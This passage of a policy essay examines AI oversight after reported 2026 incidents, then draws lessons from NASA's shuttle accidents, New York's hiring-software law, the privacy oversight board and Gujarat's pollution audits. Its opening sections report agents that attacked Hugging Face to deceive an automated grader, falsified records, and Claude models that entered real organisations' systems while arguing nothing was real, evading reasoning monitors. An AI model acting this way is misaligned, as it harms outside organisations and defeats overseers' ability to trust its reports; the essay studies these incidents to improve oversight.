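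Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. They agreed to exclude how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated the incident. The review also left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did on the message board, but not why OpenAI's staff let them continue.

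METR published a proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones. Six of the review's seven questions resembled ones in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The review left out three of METR's proposed topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

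The investigators had good access to the records within these limits. They received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not collect it from the company's systems themselves.

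The review was originally planned to last two days, and in that time the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The extra time changed the findings. The investigators had first thought that a name that appeared throughout the message board referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it usually referred to an agent that had been organising much of the others' work.

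Six days was still far too short to read everything, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR took some time to catch several of their errors and expects that others remain. The records were also not fully reliable, because the agents under investigation had experimented with falsifying them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts and no sign of larger ones, though it could not rule them out.

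OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the review, and to state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed cuts. It stated that OpenAI had not. Readers cannot check this, but METR would have warned them if it had thought the cuts misleading.

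METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also explained in a footnote that its work requires good relationships with developers and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its "judgment calls" during drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers admit this so openly, and any evaluator that needs an invitation would face the same pressure.

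The review still produced findings that OpenAI had reason to dislike. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. Early press coverage had said they broke in to steal the answers to a test, but they could already produce those answers. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. An attempt by hundreds of agents to deceive a grader is more worrying than an attempt to look up answers, and the public learned the details partly because outsiders had read the transcripts.

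### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

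In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside review, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. Preparing for the outside review had thus led Anthropic to an important discovery before the review had properly begun.

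Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. In July the company had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

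Anthropic published its first account within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, and says that its wish to publish quickly limited the analysis. Early disclosure is still worthwhile if somebody checks it afterwards. In a later test relevant to the design of such checks, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing around it was real.

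METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. But METR still needed Anthropic's consent to investigate.

Public overseers can also have accidents. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

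In September outside researchers discovered more unauthorised messages from AI agents, on more than ten websites including a high school chemistry wiki, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had already acknowledged similar activity on a German wiki, but said that it was separate from the July attack and that it had found nothing else as serious. By then the company had agreed to devote an extra 20 percent of computing power to safety monitoring, but The Next Web pointed out that this monitoring had not revealed the German activity.

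### A warning from the United Nations

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a brief on the OpenAI incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. It also warned that today's safeguards may fail once models can understand and plan around them.

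According to the same summary, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. This account is more favourable than OpenAI's own because it leaves out the staff who recognised the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

The panel's mandate is to assess the science of AI, not to prescribe policy, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The brief therefore binds nobody, and its value depends on whether governments trust the panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had argued in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel had yet to explain how it would secure and demonstrate its independence.

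### The official inquiries

American officials opened several inquiries, which differ in how far they can force OpenAI to answer. The list below combines TechSpot's report with *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which described the federal and state inquiries as ongoing on 3 November.

| Who is asking | Step taken | Legal force of that step |
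|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, due 1 October | A request, though Senate committees can issue subpoenas |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Separate letter, due 24 September | A request |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigation, in the news by 30 September | The FTC can demand documents and bring a case |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena | OpenAI must respond or challenge it in court |
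| Attorneys general of Alabama and Montana | Investigations | Depends on state law |
| Florida's attorney general | Request to a court for a temporary injunction | Binding if a judge grants it |
| Coalition of state attorneys general | Joint letter | A request |

Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on independent investigators. Those restrictions matter because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and an official with a subpoena does not have to accept such terms. Nguyen and colleagues note that, apart from Hugging Face's own account, nearly everything the public knows comes from OpenAI's report, its conference talk and the METR review. The subpoenas could end the public's dependence on these sources if the officials who issue them publish what they learn.

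### Who is responsible for a "rogue" agent?

Nguyen and colleagues think investigators may start with the wrong question. If they ask why the agents "went rogue", they treat the incident as a surprise caused by a machine, which helps the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The four authors would first examine the people who set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for certain tests and decided to continue after each alarm. They count 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. They also find it telling that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

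OpenAI's own account supports much of this. People chose to run the tests without the usual monitors, advised that the June test could continue, and resumed testing in July. ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could make a hundredfold difference, which also suggests that the company had considerable control over how its agents behaved.

But the paper makes the June decision look worse than it was. It mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, although METR counted those on the second message board, between 8 and 13 July. The staff on call in June could not have known about them. Hindsight makes this an easy mistake, and an inquiry that repeated it would judge those staff unfairly.

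Anthropic's experience shows that investigators can also make the opposite error and give too little weight to the model's behaviour. Its first report focused mainly on a badly configured test, the kind of ordinary safeguard failure that Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to look for. The longer study found that the models' behaviour was a serious problem too. Fixing only the internet connection would have left in place a tendency that could cause harm elsewhere. Investigators need to understand the model to prevent a repeat, but they can hold the company responsible without settling what goal, if any, the model was pursuing.

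### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

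*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control in the two-page Accord. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

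These measures address some of what went wrong at OpenAI. A team assigned to check the monitoring might have noticed that nobody had switched it on for the cybersecurity tests. The Accord covers training, so it also applies to models that a company never plans to sell. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives an outsider the power to stop anything.

The original text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and a government task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.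 The White House set no date for the auditors to finish, and who pays them is a separate problem.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. But American law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often used the ban against companies that broke public promises about privacy or security. If it chose to, the agency could in principle do the same to a company that promised an audit and never had one.

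The administration preferred this arrangement to legislation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A bill to make the measures mandatory would have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress, so it had poor prospects that autumn. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but in early December the measures were still voluntary.

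### Which duties will last

Most of the changes since July depend on the goodwill of the companies that made them. OpenAI wrote its own rules on monitoring and pausing, and can change them. METR's reviews took place because two developers agreed to them. In September Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but it will last only as long as their companies are willing to provide it.

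The strongest legal duties come from laws that existed before the break-ins. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act of 2024, and California's subpoena uses powers that its attorney general already had. The duty to answer a subpoena ends with the inquiry. A settlement with the FTC could last much longer, since FTC orders commonly run for twenty years and can require regular outside assessments. The FTC's investigation therefore seems the most likely of the American responses to produce a lasting obligation without a new law, though it could also end with no action.

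The Accord could still lead to binding rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among those being supervised and became law only later. Five months is also a short time for a legislature to act. Congress took more than a year to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, even with a president willing to sign it.

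## How does oversight decline once attention has moved on?

Public interest in a problem usually fades before anyone has solved it. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), using pollution as his main example. For years only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure the government can fix the problem. They gradually learn what a fix would cost and who would have to pay. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news. Downs observed that the offices and programmes governments set up during the alarm usually outlast it, though an office can survive with few staff and little to do.

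Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts a minority, when its causes also benefit many people or a few powerful ones, and when it is too dull to hold an audience for long. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 directly harmed only a few organisations, and the companies responsible are rich and have many satisfied customers. Unlike most of Downs's examples, AI will probably stay in the news, but maintaining AI oversight is dull, and newspapers will report the next break-in more readily than a vacancy in the office that might have prevented it.

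Downs did not measure the decline or say how long it takes. NASA had two similar accidents 17 years apart, and investigators traced what happened to its safety reforms in between.

### NASA's reforms after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals, but when engineers first found some after an earlier flight, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle keep flying. Similar damage then seemed normal, and each safe landing made slightly worse damage seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the "normalisation of deviance", and it did not require anyone to break a rule or hide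 anything.

A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA's safety staff had been largely absent from the critical discussions. It recommended an adequately staffed safety office at headquarters, independent of the programmes it checked and with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA stopped flights for 32 months, redesigned the joint, created the safety office, and moved shuttle management from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters.

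But the new office never got direct authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and got most of their funding from the activities they checked. In 1990 Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and they recommended funding safety work centrally. NASA had not done so by 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

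NASA began cutting shuttle costs in early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed. It planned to save 3 to 5 percent of the shuttle budget each year, partly because some people thought it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and now had too many layers of inspection. The early cuts may have done little harm, since a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration attributed them mainly to greater efficiency.

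But the cuts continued. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. NASA's outside safety panel objected that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In 1996 NASA moved shuttle management back to Houston, reversing one of its main reforms, and the official in charge at headquarters resigned. That year it also gave a single contractor much of the work of running the shuttle, including many safety inspections.

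The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published staff numbers for the whole shuttle programme:

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters (included above) | 120 | 12 | −90% |

NASA was relying more on contractors, but its own workforce, which had to supervise them, was shrinking faster than the contractor workforce. The workforce figures cover everyone on the programme, including people who did no safety work. Among the safety staff, the board found one person holding at least three posts, and it thought the number of job titles made the staff look larger than it was. The shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole.

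The schedule also became tighter. In 2001 the White House made any expansion of the International Space Station beyond a reduced design conditional on NASA controlling its costs and keeping to its plans. NASA set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, the module that would complete the American part of that design, and shuttle staff worked evenings and weekends to meet it.

### The same mistake with foam

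By then NASA had grown used to another defect. Pieces of insulating foam sometimes broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, which the shuttle's specifications did not allow. NASA treated the damage as routine maintenance and classed such events as "in-family", meaning within its past experience. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave it a lower classification than similar earlier events and twice postponed the deadline for a solution, until after Columbia's next flight.

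On 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers requested Defense Department images of the wing, but managers cancelled the request and told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the images. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's 87 safe flights between its two accidents were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had calculated that if 98 percent of flights succeeded, NASA had an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. At that rate, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is 0.98⁸⁷, or about 17 percent, so the safe flights could not rule out a 2 percent risk per flight. Nevertheless, in September 2001 a senior NASA official told the Senate that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than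 a factor of five. By the second accident, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, just under 2 percent.

The board concluded that management actions had undone the post-Challenger changes over time. It was less certain whether tight budgets had made flying unsafe, writing that there was "no straightforward answer." Because the board's members knew how Columbia's flight had ended, they may have judged NASA's managers too harshly. But outsiders had given similar warnings before the accident. In March 2000, a team NASA had set up after several close calls warned against accepting a risk merely because earlier flights had succeeded. The team also wanted NASA's safety staff to be independent overseers again. NASA stopped cutting shuttle staff that year, but the foam problem remained.

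The two accidents support Vaughan's theory less than they first appear to. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares them, so the board applied the theory to a new case with Vaughan's help rather than reaching it independently.

AI testers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a testing office approves a model after finding that it ignores a shutdown instruction in 1 percent of trials. If the next model does so in 2 percent of trials, the office can describe that as a small change from a model that caused no trouble. To guard against this, reviewers could write down, before they see any results, what rate would make them object. They could then compare each new model with that original limit as well as with the previous model.

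### New York's law on hiring software

NASA received warnings and discounted them, whereas New York City's consumer agency had arranged its work on AI hiring tools so that few warnings would reach it.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the tool favours a particular sex, race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it is using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported, and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

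The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. If the software passes 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants, the selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A ratio well below 1 may indicate bias, but the law does not set a minimum.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints. But when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

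The department had also reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Not all of these may be actual violations, and one company may have had several, so these figures don't show what share of offenders the department missed. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss as a difference of opinion. The department's reviewers did not use the enforcement workbook it had written for them or consult the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations, for instance by asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

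Even a diligent department would have found the law hard to enforce. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this definition. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 published audits. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such software, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

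### Inspection or complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways Congress can supervise government agencies and defended the one that relies on complaints. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and interest groups the means to discover and report violations, and step in when someone complains.

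McCubbins and Schwartz thought that a Congress accused of neglecting oversight might prefer to rely on complaints, which they called "fire alarms", rather than on routine inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on work that turns out to be fine, and if they check only a small sample, they can miss the violations that voters care about most. People who complain do the searching and direct attention to real grievances. This works well when people can see that something has gone wrong and know whom to tell. Airline passengers, for example, notice when their luggage is missing.

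A rejected job applicant knows much less. In the example above, the software turned down 700 women, about 100 of whom would have passed if women had passed at the same rate as men. None of the 700 can tell whether she is one of the 100, because the bias is visible only when someone compares the results for all the women with those for the men. She may not even know that software was involved, since the employer who should tell her may be breaking the law. If one affected applicant in ten suspected the software, one in ten of those complained, and a quarter of the complaints reached the department, it would hear from one affected applicant in 400. The quarter is based on the 75 percent of calls that were misdirected. The other two rates are invented, but they illustrate why a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

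American courts have a similar problem with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost points out that defendants cannot inspect the software or contest the data it uses, and that no system exists for reporting or investigating its errors. No single defendant could have discovered that one widely used program, COMPAS, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found this by analysing many cases together. Rost considers the program simple enough to audit, but nobody has a duty to do so.

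Some victims of frontier AI can raise an alarm, as Hugging Face did, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. An AI oversight body therefore needs to inspect on its own initiative, especially where harm would be hard to see. It can still encourage complaints from company employees and security researchers, who can see more than the public.

### A watchdog with one member

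The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether intelligence agencies respect civil liberties. It does this on behalf of people who usually cannot complain, because most never learn that an agency has read their messages. Its members can see the classified records. The board should have five members and needs at least three in office to act (a quorum).

The board has lost its quorum several times. For part of President Obama's first term it had no members at all. Obama had nominated two people, but the Senate had not voted on them, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that two would have been too few anyway. In early 2017 the members hurried to finish several classified reports before departures left them without a quorum again, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). No one had to decide to weaken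 the board for this to happen, because members left or their terms ended and no one replaced them in time.

President Trump created the latest vacancies deliberately in early 2025 by removing the three Democrats, which left one Republican member, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of those removed, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot conduct business as a board without three members. In May a judge ruled that removing LeBlanc and a colleague was unlawful, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court later paused the appeal to wait for a related Supreme Court case. The case was apparently still open on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of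 Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

The board has continued to publish. In April 2026, weeks before a major surveillance law was due to expire, it issued a staff report praising the law's value. The report warned that the FBI could miss threats if it failed to search the collected messages for information about Americans where appropriate. Civil liberties groups replied that a board with one member was neither independent nor really a board, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson answered that the report followed rules the full board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum.

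The staff may have been right about the law. But a quorum exists partly to make members with different views deal with one another's objections, and here they did not have to. Rules that keep an office running through a vacancy can let whoever remains act in its name. Safer rules would let staff continue inspections and publish data, but leave policy conclusions to a board with a quorum.

### Keeping posts filled and reports coming

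Letting members stay until someone replaces them is a simple protection against slow appointments. Members of the privacy board may stay for up to a year after their terms end, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, may stay until a successor takes office, with no time limit. The NTSB's rule prevents gaps, but it also lets a president keep a member they like without asking the Senate to approve anyone. Neither rule protects members from dismissal, and Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025.

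Fixed publication dates help because nobody has to decide that a subject is still interesting. The intelligence agencies published their annual surveillance figures on the same day that the privacy board issued its staff report, which expressed concern that the FBI had become too hesitant to search for Americans' information. Those searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then risen to 7,413 in 2025. Readers could therefore compare the concern with the latest increase, although the total was still far below the 2023 level.

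Setting a date for a report does not make it accurate, however. New York City also publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and officials said that the March 2026 edition contained a record number. The longer list may mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting it better. In 2023 the State Comptroller found that the city had no effective framework for governing its AI (City & State, 2023). The Comptroller audited the city again in 2026 and criticised it for still relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). Repeating the audit let the Comptroller check whether three years of activity had solved the problem found in 2023.

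### A duty to reply

The Columbia investigators examined more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle and found that the agency had rejected the advice of many outside panels. Congress had created a permanent safety panel in 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts, but the investigators described it as often not very influential. More reviews would probably not have helped unless NASA had also been required to respond to them.

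The NTSB has a better arrangement, although it cannot enforce its recommendations. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days of receiving one. The reply must say whether the department will carry out all, part or none of it, and give a timetable or the reasons for refusing. The NTSB tracks each recommendation publicly and judges whether the response is acceptable. By its own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly 80 percent of its recommendations.

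That figure does not prove that the duty to reply works, because it includes recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and others who have no such duty, and the NTSB itself decides what counts as acceptable. Its investigators also have a strong reputation, and they often make recommendations soon after a crash, when refusing looks bad.

Some recommendations also take decades to carry out. After a fatal train collision in 1969, the NTSB urged railways to install equipment that could stop a train automatically. Congress required this in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing the equipment at the end of 2020. The public record of unanswered advice did not prevent those deaths, but it gave Congress a specific proposal with a long history when the public was paying attention again.

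AI developers have no comparable duty to answer the outside groups that examine their models. When METR published its review of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was not required to reply publicly. A legal deadline would be a small burden on developers, though 90 days would be too long for an unreleased model, which could be on sale by then. Developers should have to answer pre-release findings before they release the model. After an incident, it seems reasonable to give them a few weeks to reply and to keep each recommendation on a public list until someone outside the company agrees to close it.

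### When a duty becomes a formality

One objection is that companies and agencies will turn these duties into paperwork, as NASA did. The Columbia investigators found that independent checks had gradually given way to detailed processes that produced huge amounts of data and "unwarranted consensus". Before each launch, all the responsible managers signed a statement that the shuttle was ready, and the investigators thought that so many signatures in effect left nobody accountable. A developer with a deadline could easily answer every recommendation with a stock reply such as "we take this seriously and are reviewing our processes".

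Lawmakers can make it harder for developers to give empty answers to an overseer's recommendations by requiring a decision, a date and evidence that someone can check. "We will monitor all training runs by 1 March" is specific enough to be proved false, whereas "we are strengthening monitoring" is too vague. Refusals that come with reasons are a good sign, because an overseer whose recommendations are all accepted may be asking only for things the developer already planned to do.

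Someone also has to repeat part of the oversight body's work. New York's consumer department reviewed 32 companies superficially and recorded one problem, which might have looked like good news if the Comptroller's staff had not examined the same audits. An AI oversight body could send a random tenth of its closed cases to outside reviewers each year and publish how often they disagree with its findings. If they never disagree, the body could add a few cases with known mistakes, without telling the reviewers, to test whether they are still checking.

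Some duties will fail this test, and legislators should repeal them or give them to someone else. Staff who spend time on reports that nobody uses have less time for inspections, and in a small office losing that time may do more harm than dropping the reports. Before repealing a duty, though, legislators should check whether it has become useless or has merely gone a long time without finding a problem. NASA, for example, cut its inspections when the shuttle seemed to be flying safely.

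## How do pay and careers bias a reviewer's judgement?

An oversight body can keep its posts filled and its inspections on schedule and still publish false reports if its reviewers gain by being lenient. The effect of these incentives is hard to study, because lenient reviewers may seek out the jobs that reward leniency. In the best study, economists in western India avoided this problem by choosing at random which factories could select and pay their own pollution auditors. They then checked the auditors' reports.

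### Auditing factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But factories chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator rarely checked their work. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

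Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They picked about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
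- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that they might. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93 percent as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance 29 percent of the time.

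Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported far more violations at the factories that had not chosen them. The fall therefore did not come only from honest firms joining the new system.

The factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). This difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

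Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

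The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year. Backchecks may have helped too. Audit firms that had recently had one also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they began to expect checks there. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus, and they call the evidence on backchecks tentative. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without checks, for example, auditors could keep a higher fee and go on inventing readings.

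Inspecting factories more often, without other changes, had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a parallel trial in which government inspectors visited some factories about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, with factories paying a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, does not report whether auditors have stayed honest since. The researchers had warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if auditors colluded with the people checking them.

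### When does honesty pay?

A simple calculation shows why the old system produced so many false reports. Suppose an auditor who reports honestly loses a client worth 24,000 rupees, while one who reports falsely keeps the client but has a 20 percent chance of getting caught. If the penalty is F, a false report costs the auditor 0.2 × F on average. Honesty pays only if

0.2 × F > 24,000, so F > 120,000 rupees,

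which is five times the fee.

The calculation assumes that the auditor cares only about money and treats a 20 percent chance of losing 120,000 rupees as equal to a certain loss of 24,000. It also assumes that factories always drop honest auditors and always keep lenient ones, and that each factory is worth only one year's fee to the auditor. Finally, it mixes the two halves of the experiment, taking the price of 24,000 rupees from the old system and the 20 percent backcheck rate from the new one. The chance of getting caught was much lower under the old system. If it was 1 percent, the penalty would have had to exceed 2.4 million rupees.

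Gujarat's rules already included a heavy penalty, but the regulator almost never looked for reasons to use it. A team of auditors could take up to 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team that lost its licence would lose about 360,000 rupees in annual fees. Such a team would do better financially to be honest if the chance of getting caught was above one in 15. More generally, a reviewer with n equally valuable clients, who would lose all of them if caught, does better to be honest when the chance of getting caught is above 1/n.

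Random assignment removes the 24,000 rupees from the calculation, because a factory cannot dismiss an auditor it did not choose. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking all the measurements still cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more in travel, samples and laboratory fees than making them up. Even with random assignment and a flat fee, the penalty for making them up would have to exceed 26,000 ÷ 0.2, or 130,000 rupees. An oversight body that stops companies from choosing their reviewers still has to check that the reviewers do the work.

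### Ratings that borrowers pay for

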